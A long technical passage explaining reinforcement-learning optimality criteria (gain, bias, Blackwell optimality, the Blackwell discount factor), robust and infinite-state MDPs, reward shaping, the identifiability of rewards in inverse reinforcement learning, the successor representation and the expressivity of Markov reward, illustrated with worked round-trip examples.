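The gain can't distinguish between policies in tasks that end. In chess, for example, winning and losing both have a gain of 0. The bias distinguishes them because in such tasks it equals the expected total reward.

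The gain can also be extremely sensitive to small risks. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step but has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of entering a state after which every reward is 0. Its expected total reward is a million, but its gain is 0. A safe policy that receives 0.01 per step has a higher gain, although it needs 100 million steps to collect a million. If the risk were zero, the first policy's gain would jump to 1. Discounted value has no such jump because it changes continuously with the transition probabilities.

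### From gain to Blackwell optimality

The gain leaves many policies tied, so the bias is a sensible tiebreaker. A policy is bias-optimal if, among the policies with the highest gain, it has the highest bias in every state.

Suppose the long trip pays 3 instead of 4. Both kinds of trip then have a gain of 1, but "always short" has a bias of 0 at home and "always long" has a bias of −1. The short trips are therefore bias-optimal, and they are also better at every discount factor below 1.

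Two policies can have the same gain and the same bias but different discounted values. Suppose an agent can earn 2 immediately, or 1 immediately and 1 at the next step, with no rewards afterwards. Both options have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first is better at every γ below 1. The difference, 1 − γ, is in the terms of the expansion that vanish as γ approaches 1.

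Blackwell proposed looking for a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. In 1969 Arthur Veinott introduced a sequence of criteria that lead up to it. As Dewanto and Gallagher present them, a policy π∗ is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every state s,

lim (V_π∗(s) − Vπ(s))/(1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1

A policy is gain optimal if it is n-discount optimal for n = −1, and bias optimal if it is n-discount optimal for n = 0. Each increase of n by one also compares policies on the next term of the Laurent expansion of the discounted value. Veinott showed that once n reaches the number of states, policies that are still tied for best are tied on all later terms too, so they are Blackwell optimal.

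| Criterion | What it compares | A tie it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Reward per step in the long run | Losing 100 once, or not |
| Bias, among gain-optimal policies | Lasting lead in total reward | 2 now, or 1 now and 1 at the next step |
| Blackwell | Discounted value at every γ near 1 | Only policies with equal values at every such γ |

This ordering is lexicographic, so the bias matters only if the gains are equal, and later terms matter only if the biases are equal too. Blackwell optimality therefore uses information that the gain loses, but that information never outweighs a difference in gain. The safe 0.01 per step still ranks above the expected million, and the smallest permanent improvement justifies any one-off loss. A designer who considers that unreasonable can use a fixed γ, which sets a definite exchange rate between present and future reward.

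### The Blackwell discount factor

A Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every finite Markov decision process. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarizes the proof, which starts from the fact that the Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear. Solving them gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as it did for the two round trips. At any given state, the values of two policies are therefore equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which no two policies change places at any state. A policy that is optimal just above that point stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

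Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the round trip, it is 0.768. If the threshold is known, solving an ordinary discounted problem with a higher γ gives a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is also gain-optimal.

It is easy to confuse this threshold with a weaker one, the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik separate the two with an agent that has three options:

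- Option A pays 1 at once.
- Option B pays 0, then 6, then −8.
- Option C pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

Options A, B and C have values 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², respectively. B is better than A when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. From 1/2 onwards A is optimal, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. But at γ = 3/4, C also has a value of 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that discount factor may return C, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that Dewanto and Gallagher, among others, had earlier treated the weaker threshold as sufficient.

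The example also shows that raising γ can move the optimal choice away from the Blackwell-optimal one. Option A is optimal at γ = 0.2, not optimal at 0.4 and optimal again at 0.6. The same paper proves that such reversals can happen any number of times and at any chosen discount factors, even with only two policies. In the construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other leads through a chain of rewards. The value of the chain is a polynomial in γ, so one can choose the rewards to make it cross 1 at any desired discount factors.

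So no single γ below 1 is high enough for all environments. In the earlier example, the agent prefers to wait D steps for a doubled reward only if γ is above 2^(−1/D), which approaches 1 as D grows. In the one-in-a-million risk example, the Blackwell discount factor is about 1 − 10⁻⁸.

For a given environment, Grand-Clément and Petrik do provide a sufficient γ. Suppose there are S states, and every transition probability and reward is a whole number divided by m, where the whole numbers for the rewards have size at most r. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, with

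η = 1/(2N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), N = 2S − 1, L = 2S r m^(2S) 4^S

They obtain this by writing the condition that two policies have equal value as a polynomial equation in γ. The polynomial always has a root at γ = 1, and a theorem from algebra gives a minimum distance between any two different roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The last point below 1 where the two policies' values cross must therefore be at least that far from 1.

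The bound is extremely conservative. For the round trip, S = 3, m = 1 and r = 4, so N = 5, L = 1,536 and η is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, while the true distance from the threshold to 1 is about 0.23. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round 1 − η to 1. The bound is more useful in theory, where it gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem description.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if γ is too close to 1, limited numerical precision hides the smaller terms of the expansion, and the computed policy may be only gain-optimal or bias-optimal. They recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1, which is difficult to choose without knowing the threshold.

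### Which optimality orders data can identify

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Boone and Tuynman ask what happens when an algorithm has to estimate them from noisy observations. They assume the agent can get from any state to any other, so it cannot become trapped before it has explored everything.

Ties are the main difficulty. When the long trip pays exactly 3, "always short" is the only bias-optimal policy. If the estimated payment is 3.01, long trips appear to have the higher gain, and an algorithm that uses the estimate will choose them. More data shrinks the error, but the estimate can still be slightly too high after any finite amount of data.

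Boone and Tuynman's algorithm solves this problem by treating small differences in estimated gain as ties, which it breaks by comparing bias. It picks actions at random, estimates the environment and applies the same rule at higher orders. Its tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimation errors, so the algorithm can eventually distinguish true ties from true differences. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy tends to zero for every order, from gain to Blackwell optimality.

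It is harder for an algorithm to stop after finitely many steps and guarantee, with a probability of at least 95%, that its recommendation is optimal. Boone and Tuynman prove that this is possible if and only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a policy that satisfies the average-reward optimality equations for gain and bias. Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal, and every Bellman-optimal policy is gain-optimal, but neither statement holds in reverse.

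With a payment of 3, both round-trip policies are Bellman-optimal. "Always long" has biases of −1, 0 and 1, and its Bellman equation at home gives the short and long trips the same score. Replacing three short trips with one long trip leaves the total reward unchanged. But the running total of an agent that always takes long trips is on average 1 lower than that of an agent that always takes short trips, because it is often partway to its next payment.

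No algorithm can give the guarantee when the payment is exactly 3. If it stopped and recommended the short trips, it would be almost as likely to do the same at a payment of 3.000001, where only the long trips are gain-optimal. If it recommended the long trips, it would be almost as likely to recommend them at 2.999999, where only the short trips are gain-optimal. This argument applies even to gain optimality, although both choices are gain-optimal at exactly 3. With the original payment of 4, the optimal action at home has a lead of 1/3, so an algorithm can eventually rule out every environment in which the short trips are better.

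The condition is the same at every order, which is surprising because Blackwell optimality is a much stronger requirement than gain optimality. Its practical importance depends on how often exact ties occur. Ties are unlikely when rewards are measured, but designers tend to choose round numbers, such as −1 per step, which easily produce them. The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, and Boone and Tuynman suggest that guarantees for nearly optimal policies may still be possible.

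### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of plausible transition probabilities, and the agent maximizes its value in the worst case. The results depend on how the worst case can vary. In an sa-rectangular model, it can vary separately for each state and action. In an s-rectangular model, it can vary separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

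In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) show that a worst case for the average reward may not exist. In their example, the agent has no choices and earns 0 in its starting state. At each step it leaves with probability α, moving either to a state where the reward is −1 forever or to one where it is 0 forever. The probability of moving to the −1 state is at most α(1 − α) per step, so the worst average reward for a given positive α is −(1 − α). This approaches −1 as α shrinks, but at α = 0 the agent never leaves and its average reward is 0. With discounting, a worst case does exist, for example α = 1/11 when γ = 0.99.

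For sa-rectangular models, the agent still has a best policy for the worst-case average as long as the set of probabilities is compact (roughly, bounded and including its boundary). This policy can be deterministic and independent of history. But there may be no Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that is exactly optimal for all γ close enough to 1. With infinitely many plausible environments, the worst-case values of two policies can keep crossing as γ approaches 1. Some policy still always comes within any chosen margin of the best discounted value per step for all γ close enough to 1.

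Grand-Clément and colleagues rule out these oscillations by requiring that simple enough functions define the set of probabilities. Nearly all sa-rectangular models used in practice meet this condition. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already linked robust discounted and average optimality for γ close to 1, and Grand-Clément and Petrik had extended their bound to sets with finitely many corner points.

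In s-rectangular models, even an average-optimal policy may not exist, and when one does, it may have to be time-dependent and randomized. The guarantees for ordinary finite Markov decision processes therefore do not automatically hold for an agent that hedges against errors in its model.

### Waiting without end

A Blackwell-optimal policy may also not exist when there are infinitely many states. For example, suppose an agent starts in state 1. In state n it can either stop and earn 1 − 1/n at every step from then on, or wait, earn 0 for that step and move to state n + 1.

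Stopping in state n has a gain of 1 − 1/n, so stopping one state later is always better. Never stopping has a gain of 0. No policy maximizes average reward, because gains can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

An agent that discounts does have a best policy. In state n it compares stopping now with stopping one step later, and it stops if

1 − 1/n ≥ γ(1 − 1/(n + 1))

This simplifies to n² ≥ 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 10, so the agent stops in state 4. Stopping there has a value of 5.47 from state 1, compared with 5.40 for stopping in state 3 and 5.25 for stopping in state 5. At γ = 0.99 the agent stops in state 10, and at γ = 0.9999 in state 100.

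No policy is Blackwell optimal, because the best stopping point keeps moving as γ approaches 1. The best values at these three discount factors, multiplied by 1 − γ, are about 0.55, 0.82 and 0.98, and the scaled values converge to 1. However, the best policies converge to never stopping, which earns nothing and is therefore the worst possible policy.

The same can happen as the agent's lifetime increases. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. His example has a single reward that grows over time, like the one that an agent with a constant horizon never collected. An agent that lives for m steps collects the reward at step m. As m goes to infinity, so does the collection time, and an agent that followed the limiting policy would never collect the reward.

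In the stopping problem, a designer can avoid the difficulty by accepting a nearly optimal policy. Stopping in state 100 earns at most 0.01 less per step than any alternative. But the average-reward criterion does not specify how large a loss is acceptable, so the designer has to add a tolerance.

### Overtaking and the limits of a single number

Another way to compare endless streams of rewards is to look at their running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, stream x is at least as good as stream y if

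lim inf Σₜ₌₀ᵀ (xₜ − yₜ) ≥ 0 as T → ∞

In words, for any positive margin, there is a time after which the running total of x is never behind that of y by more than the margin. (Some authors use slightly different versions.) When the long trip gives a reward of 4, the long trips are behind for the last time after five steps, with a total of 4 against 5, so they overtake the short trips. When it gives 3, the short trips are never behind, and the criterion prefers them even though the gains are equal. The criterion is therefore sensitive to finite losses without discounting.

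The overtaking criterion cannot compare every pair of streams. For example, the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … is ahead of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … by 1 after one step, behind by 1 after two, ahead by 1 after three, and so on forever, so neither is at least as good as the other. Averaging the running totals, as the Cesàro definition of bias does, would make these two equal, but it fails for other streams. In the stopping problem, there is still no best policy under the overtaking criterion, because stopping one state later always overtakes.

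It is natural to hope for a better formula, but two results in economics severely limit what any formula can do. They concern two requirements:

- Anonymity: swapping the rewards at two times does not change how good a stream is.
- Strong Pareto: raising the reward at one or more times, without lowering it at any other, makes a stream better.

Peter Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete ranking satisfies both requirements if it must also be continuous, meaning that uniformly small changes in rewards cannot abruptly reverse the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity*, proved without assuming continuity that no function assigning a real number to every infinite stream satisfies both requirements, even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

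To prove this, let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 at time n if qₙ is below r and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) must get a higher number than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

Now take a larger real number s. The stream x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. If the extra 1 in y(r) is at a time when x(s) has a 0, we can swap it with a 0 in y(r) at a time when x(s) has a 1. By anonymity, the swap doesn't change the number assigned to y(r). By strong Pareto, x(s) then has a higher number than y(r), so the gap for s is entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore have its own gap, and each gap would contain a rational number that no other gap contains.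 This is impossible, because there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1 and only countably many rational ones.

A discounted sum registers every improvement but gives earlier times more weight. The gain treats all times alike but misses finite improvements. Overtaking registers every improvement and treats all times alike, but it leaves some streams unranked. Among complete rankings that meet both requirements, the theorem rules out only those that a single real number per stream can represent.

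The result matters less for a finite Markov decision process, because the designer only has to find a good policy, not rank every imaginable reward stream. Gain and bias give two numbers per state, and a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold selects the right policy with just one. Blackwell optimality still doesn't treat all times alike, since it prefers a reward of 2 now to rewards of 1 now and 1 at the next step, but it favors early rewards only to break ties.

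### When discounted and average value agree

The expansion links discounted value to the gain as γ approaches 1. Hutter instead keeps the discount weights fixed and lets the time step k grow. The rewards can be any bounded sequence, even one that does not come from a Markov decision process, and the weights can be any sequence that never increases and has a finite sum. The discounted value at step k is the weighted average of the rewards from k onwards. Hutter proves that if this value converges as k grows, and the ordinary average reward also converges, the two limits are equal.

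Often only one of the limits exists. Under "always long" at γ = 0.9, the average converges to 4/3, but the discounted value per unit of weight keeps cycling through 1.20, 1.33 and 1.48 as the agent moves around the loop. A more extreme example is a reward stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its average tends to 1/2, but with geometric weights its discounted value per unit of weight alternates between values ever closer to 0 and ever closer to 1, because the runs grow much longer than the effective horizon.

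In the reverse case, the runs double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s. The average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. But with weights of 1/(k ln² k), the discounted value converges to 1/2, because the agent looks so far ahead that it always averages over many runs.

If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, convergence of the average reward guarantees convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value guarantees convergence of the average reward. Geometric weights have a constant horizon, so only the second result applies to them. Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) have a horizon proportional to age, so both results apply and either limit exists exactly when the other does.

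Hutter favours such weights because they do not require choosing a fixed time scale. They are also time-consistent, because each weight is attached to a date rather than a delay. But they make an agent short-sighted in its early steps. In the stopping problem, if an agent with these weights starts in state 1 at step 1, stopping in state n has value (n − 1)/n². This is highest at n = 2, so the agent waits once, then stops and earns 1/2 per step forever.

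## What a value function keeps and loses of the reward

The calculations so far have all gone from rewards to values. Working backwards from values or behaviour shows how much information about the rewards each one preserves.

### From values back to rewards

The action values of the optimal policy preserve the most. Rearranging their Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

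V∗(s′) is the highest action value in s′, so anyone who knows the action values, the transition probabilities and γ can calculate the expected reward exactly. In the round-trip example at γ = 0.9, the action values at home are 11.76 for the short trip and 11.96 for the long one. The short trip's reward is therefore 11.76 − 0.9 × 11.96, which is 1 up to rounding.

Action values do not show how the reward depends on the next state. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery stays high after 80% of searches. A reward of 1 for every search has the same expected value as a reward of 1.25 for only the searches that leave the battery high, so both give the same action values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call such a change S′-redistribution and prove that these are the only changes to the reward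 that leave the action values the same. One special case is any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

The state values of a single policy preserve less:

Vπ(s) − γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a)

The right-hand side is the reward averaged over the policy's own actions. For "always long", this gives the rewards 0, 0 and 4 but no information about the short trip's reward. For the agent that tosses a coin at home, the average reward at home is 0.5, which could come from rewards of 1 and 0 or of 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging loses no information about the reward if it depends only on the state.

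The value of the starting state alone doesn't show when rewards arrive. A value of 11.96 could come from a reward of 4 at every third step, a reward of 1.196 at every step, or a single immediate reward of 11.96.

The optimal policy loses the most information about the reward because it contains no amounts. "Always long" is optimal for every final payment above 3.35. It is also optimal if every reward is 0, since every policy is then optimal. Any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy chooses and 0 for every other action.

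### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent while it learns, which is called reward shaping. This can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the long trip gives a reward of 3, so that the short trips are better at every discount factor below 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for setting out on the long trip. At γ = 0.9, "always long" then has a home value of 3.43/0.271, or about 12.66, compared with 10 for short trips. The agent therefore learns to take the long trip, which is worse under the original reward.

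A form of bonus that avoids this problem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Over a whole course of events, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

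Every term except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, and the remainder after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ), tends to zero. The return from state s therefore falls by Φ(s) whatever the agent does. The value of every action in s falls by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In tasks that end, the potential has to be 0 in the final state because every reward there must remain 0.

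The designer can give the bonus of 1 in this way by setting Φ to 1.11 in the first middle state and to 0 elsewhere. The agent receives 1 for setting out and loses 1.11 at the next step, which is a loss of 1 when discounted back to home. The bonus now cancels out, and the short trips remain optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes also preserve them, such as raising the reward for the long trip from 4 to 5.

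Shaping can also move an entire reward to an earlier step. With the original reward of 4, let Φ be 0 at home, 3.6 in the first middle state and 4 in the second. The long trip then gives a reward of 3.24 on departure and nothing afterwards, and the home values are the same as in the original.

If the potential is V∗, the shaped reward becomes Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), the advantage of the action. The advantage is 0 for the long trip and about −0.20 for the short trip. An agent with γ = 0 could act optimally on this reward, because each action's immediate reward already includes its later consequences.

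### Which changes remain invisible

For each of many kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues group together all reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The data are sufficient for a purpose if all the reward functions within each group give the same answer for that purpose. Further processing of the data can't reduce the ambiguity about which reward function produced them.

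| What someone knows | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Action values | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of a noisily rational agent | S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal |
| The return of every course of events from the start | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and changes to unreachable transitions |
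| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Exact comparisons of fragments | Rescaling, changes to impossible transitions and, in some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |

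Here, a noisily rational agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β is a known number. Its mistakes are informative because it makes worse mistakes less often.

Noise makes comparisons more informative too. In the usual model, which designers also use to learn rewards from human judgements, the probability of preferring one fragment to another is a logistic function of β times the difference between their returns. Suppose someone compares a single transition with doing nothing, which has a return of 0, and prefers the transition with probability P. The transition's reward is then (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). With β = 1, a preference rate of 73% implies a reward of about 1. This inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

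A person who compares outcomes without ever making mistakes reveals only how they rank them. Suppose a task ends after one step with a reward of 0, 1 or 20. Replacing 20 with 5 wouldn't change any comparison between these outcomes. But a 10% chance of 20 is worth more than a certain 1, while a 10% chance of 5 is worth less. So error-free comparisons may not be enough to choose a policy when outcomes are random. Every other kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

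Knowing both the action values and the returns narrows down the reward more than knowing either alone. Shaping changes the action values but not always the returns, while S′-redistribution changes the returns but not the action values.

### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment may matter in another. Suppose a designer uses Q∗ as the reward function for an agent with γ = 0. At home the agent compares 11.96 with 11.76 and sets out on the long trip, so it behaves optimally. (Pitis calls a process with substitute rewards but the same optimal behaviour an optimizing MDP.)

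Suppose the first middle state now leads straight home, so the long trip takes two steps and earns nothing. The agent still compares 11.96 with 11.76, so it still takes the long trip. It earns 0 per step when it could have earned 1. If the designer had used the old transitions and γ to calculate the reward from Q∗, and then found the best policy for the new environment, the agent would have switched to short trips.

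Using the correct discount factor does not always prevent this failure. Suppose the designer records the version with the early reward by state and action, giving 3.24 for setting out on the long trip and 0 for its other steps. In the new environment the agent can collect 3.24 every two steps, which at γ = 0.9 appears to be worth 3.24/0.19, or about 17.05. It therefore chooses the long trip, although the trip's true value is 0. If the designer had recorded the shaping for each transition, going directly from the first middle state to home would have a reward of −3.6, which after discounting would cancel the earlier 3.24. The guarantee for potential-based shaping holds in every environment, but only if the added reward is recalculated for the transitions that actually occur.

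But letting the reward depend on the next state creates another problem. The agent never went directly from the first middle state to home in the old environment, so data from that environment don't limit the reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. If we assign any number to each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, some reward function has those numbers as its expected rewards in the second environment and still produces the same action values as the true reward function in the first.

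The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. They require the rewards for the possible next states to have the original average under the old probabilities and the chosen average under the new ones. A solution exists because two different probability distributions are always linearly independent. The result also covers everything calculated from action values, including optimal policies. It doesn't apply if the reward is known to depend only on the state and action, because the action values then determine the reward.

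### What a second agent reveals

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. Such an agent takes every action with nonzero probability, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities shows how much better one is than the other.

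Even a complete record of this policy leaves one number per state undetermined. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Changing v amounts to potential-based shaping. The round-trip example has four unknown rewards, one for the short trip and three for the steps of the long trip. The policy gives only the odds of choosing one trip over the other at home, so three numbers remain unknown.

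Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor or environment can help identify the reward. Any reward that explains both agents' behaviour must differ from the true one by an amount that is a shaping term for each agent. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if two different potentials, one for each environment, can turn the true reward into the same shaped reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this can happen only when at least one of the potentials is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. No policy reveals the constant, because adding c to every reward raises every value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

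The original and prepaid versions of the long trip, for example, lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the short trips are worth 3.33, the original long trips 2.98 and the prepaid long trips 4.93, so the short trips are better in the original version and the long trips are better in the prepaid one. An observer who sees how an agent with this discount factor behaves can therefore tell which version it faces.

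Two discount factors aren't always enough, though. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the condition of Cao and colleagues with one that is easier to check. For two agents in the same environment, subtracting every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the results gives a matrix whose rank (its number of linearly independent rows) must be one less than the number of states. In the round-trip example the two trips differ only at home, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

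It is easy to find a change that both agents miss. Add 0.63, −1.6 and 1 to the rewards for the three steps of the long trip. Seen from home, this adds

0.63 − 1.6γ + γ² = (γ − 0.7)(γ − 0.9)

to the value of each long trip, which is 0 at both discount factors. A third discount factor would expose the change. Each agent reveals one number, and apart from the constant there are three to find.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when the state includes a variable, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own previous value. A bonus for sunny days, for example, adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects a decision. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can reduce the ambiguity. A practical difficulty is that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated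 transition probabilities.

### Inference with a wrong discount factor

Observers rarely know the discount factor of the agent they are watching. The standard models of how demonstrators behave are wrong in most applications, and Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to determine exactly which errors each model can tolerate. A wrong discount factor is particularly hard to tolerate because reward shaping that has no effect on behavior at one discount factor can change behavior at another.

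Suppose the true discount factor is γ and the observer assumes g instead. The observer can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by gΦ(s′) − Φ(s). We can rewrite this difference as

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets doesn't affect an agent that uses the true γ. The rest is a bonus for reaching s′, and since Φ can be as large as we like, the bonus can outweigh all the real rewards. So even a tiny error in the discount factor means that some reward functions that fit the data perfectly can lead to the wrong behaviour, unless all actions lead to the same next states. The error does no harm if the observer also plans with g in the original environment, because the agent imitates the demonstrator.

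Knowing more about the rewards limits the damage from assuming the wrong discount factor but doesn't remove it. Suppose an observer watches a noisily rational agent with γ = 0.9 on the round trips. The observer knows β and every reward except the final payment, but assumes a discount factor of 0.7. From the agent's choices at home, the observer can tell that the long trip has an advantage of about 0.196 over the short one. To explain this advantage, the observer has to infer a payment of 5.34, when the true payment is 4. If the short trip's reward later rises to 1.4, the short trips are worth 14 at the true discount factor and the long trips 11.96. An agent trained on the inferred payment would value the long trips at 15.97 and wrongly choose them.

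The extreme case is to assume a discount factor of 0. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods do this implicitly, by treating the demonstrator as if it cared only about immediate reward. The reward such a method infers then also includes the value of future rewards, as Q∗ did when it served as a reward function.

### Distances between reward functions

An inferred reward function may be close to the true one without being equivalent to it. Comparing the two number by number would be misleading, because equivalent reward functions can assign different numbers to the same step. The original and prepaid versions, for example, differ by 3.24 at one step and by 4 at another, yet they are equivalent at γ = 0.9. Two distance measures, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) and STARC (standardised reward comparison), remove differences due to shaping and scale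 before comparing reward functions. EPIC doesn't require the transition probabilities, while STARC uses them to remove differences due to S′-redistribution as well.

One way to remove shaping is to replace each reward with the advantage of the action under some fixed policy. Setting out on the long trip has an advantage of 0.53 under "always short" at γ = 0.9, in both the original and the prepaid version. At γ = 0.7, the advantage is −0.23 in the original and 1.05 in the prepaid version. A small distance between two rewards at one discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee that they are close for an agent that uses another.

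### The successor representation

Occupancy counts an agent's visits separately from the rewards they earn, but only from one starting state. The successor representation does the same for every starting state. As Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, define it, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ when the agent starts in s and follows the policy π:

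Mπ(s, s′) = Eπ[Σₖ γᵏ 1(sₜ₊ₖ = s′) | sₜ = s]

The term 1(sₜ₊ₖ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t + k and 0 otherwise. When rewards depend only on the state, multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and summing over states gives the value, as with occupancy.

For "always long" at γ = 0.9, the discounted visit counts starting from home are 3.69, 3.32 and 2.99, which are ten times the occupancies. If the final payment rises from 4 to 5, the value of home becomes 5 × 2.99, or about 14.94, without any new learning. A version of the successor representation that also records the first action covers rewards that depend on actions. The successor representation has its own Bellman equation, so an agent can learn it in much the same way as a value function.

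An agent that stores the successor representations of several policies can evaluate all of them as soon as it gets a new reward function. In each state it can then take the action with the highest action value under any of these policies. The resulting policy is at least as good as each of them, but it may not be optimal for the new reward.

The successor representation stays valid when the rewards change but not when the transitions do. If the first middle state began to lead straight home, the stored predictions would still include visits to the second middle state. A reward for each state and action can remain correct in a new environment, but the agent has to plan again.

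A discounted sum of visits also doesn't show how many visits there were. At γ = 0.5, a single visit now counts as 1, and so do visits at every step from the next one onwards, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. If each visit gives the same reward, the two are equally good. But if the reward starts at 1 and halves with every visit, as the pleasure of eating ice cream might, the single visit is worth 1 and the repeated visits are worth 2/3. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that with such diminishing rewards, a Bellman equation can't be written using immediate reward and value alone. They instead use a modified successor representation that gives each repeat visit a lower weight.

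## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Recovering a reward from values or behaviour assumes that a reward exists. Designers usually start with a task and have to find a reward function for it, but some simple tasks can't be expressed by any reward function. Pitis's combination of work and play was one example, because it had two discount factors. There are also such tasks with a single discount factor, even in an environment with only two states and two actions.

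### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task that a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to a learning agent. They define three kinds of task for a finite environment, meaning a Markov decision process without its rewards:

- A set of acceptable policies. The designer marks some of the deterministic policies as acceptable and rejects all the others.
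- An ordering of policies. The designer says which policies are better than which others, and may leave some pairs uncompared.
- An ordering of courses of events. The designer compares sequences of N states and actions from the starting state. This makes it possible to say, for example, that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is acceptable, and so is reaching a subgoal within twenty.

A reward function expresses a task if the values it produces satisfy every comparison in the task. Policies are compared by their value from the starting state, and courses of events by their discounted return over the N steps. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, they must all have the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. A weaker version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. The states, actions,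 transitions and γ are fixed in advance, and the reward must be Markov. The definition does not depend on how quickly an agent would learn from the reward.

Some tasks cannot be expressed for a trivial reason. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they have the same value from the start state, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not. Few people would want to draw that distinction.

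### Keeping to one side

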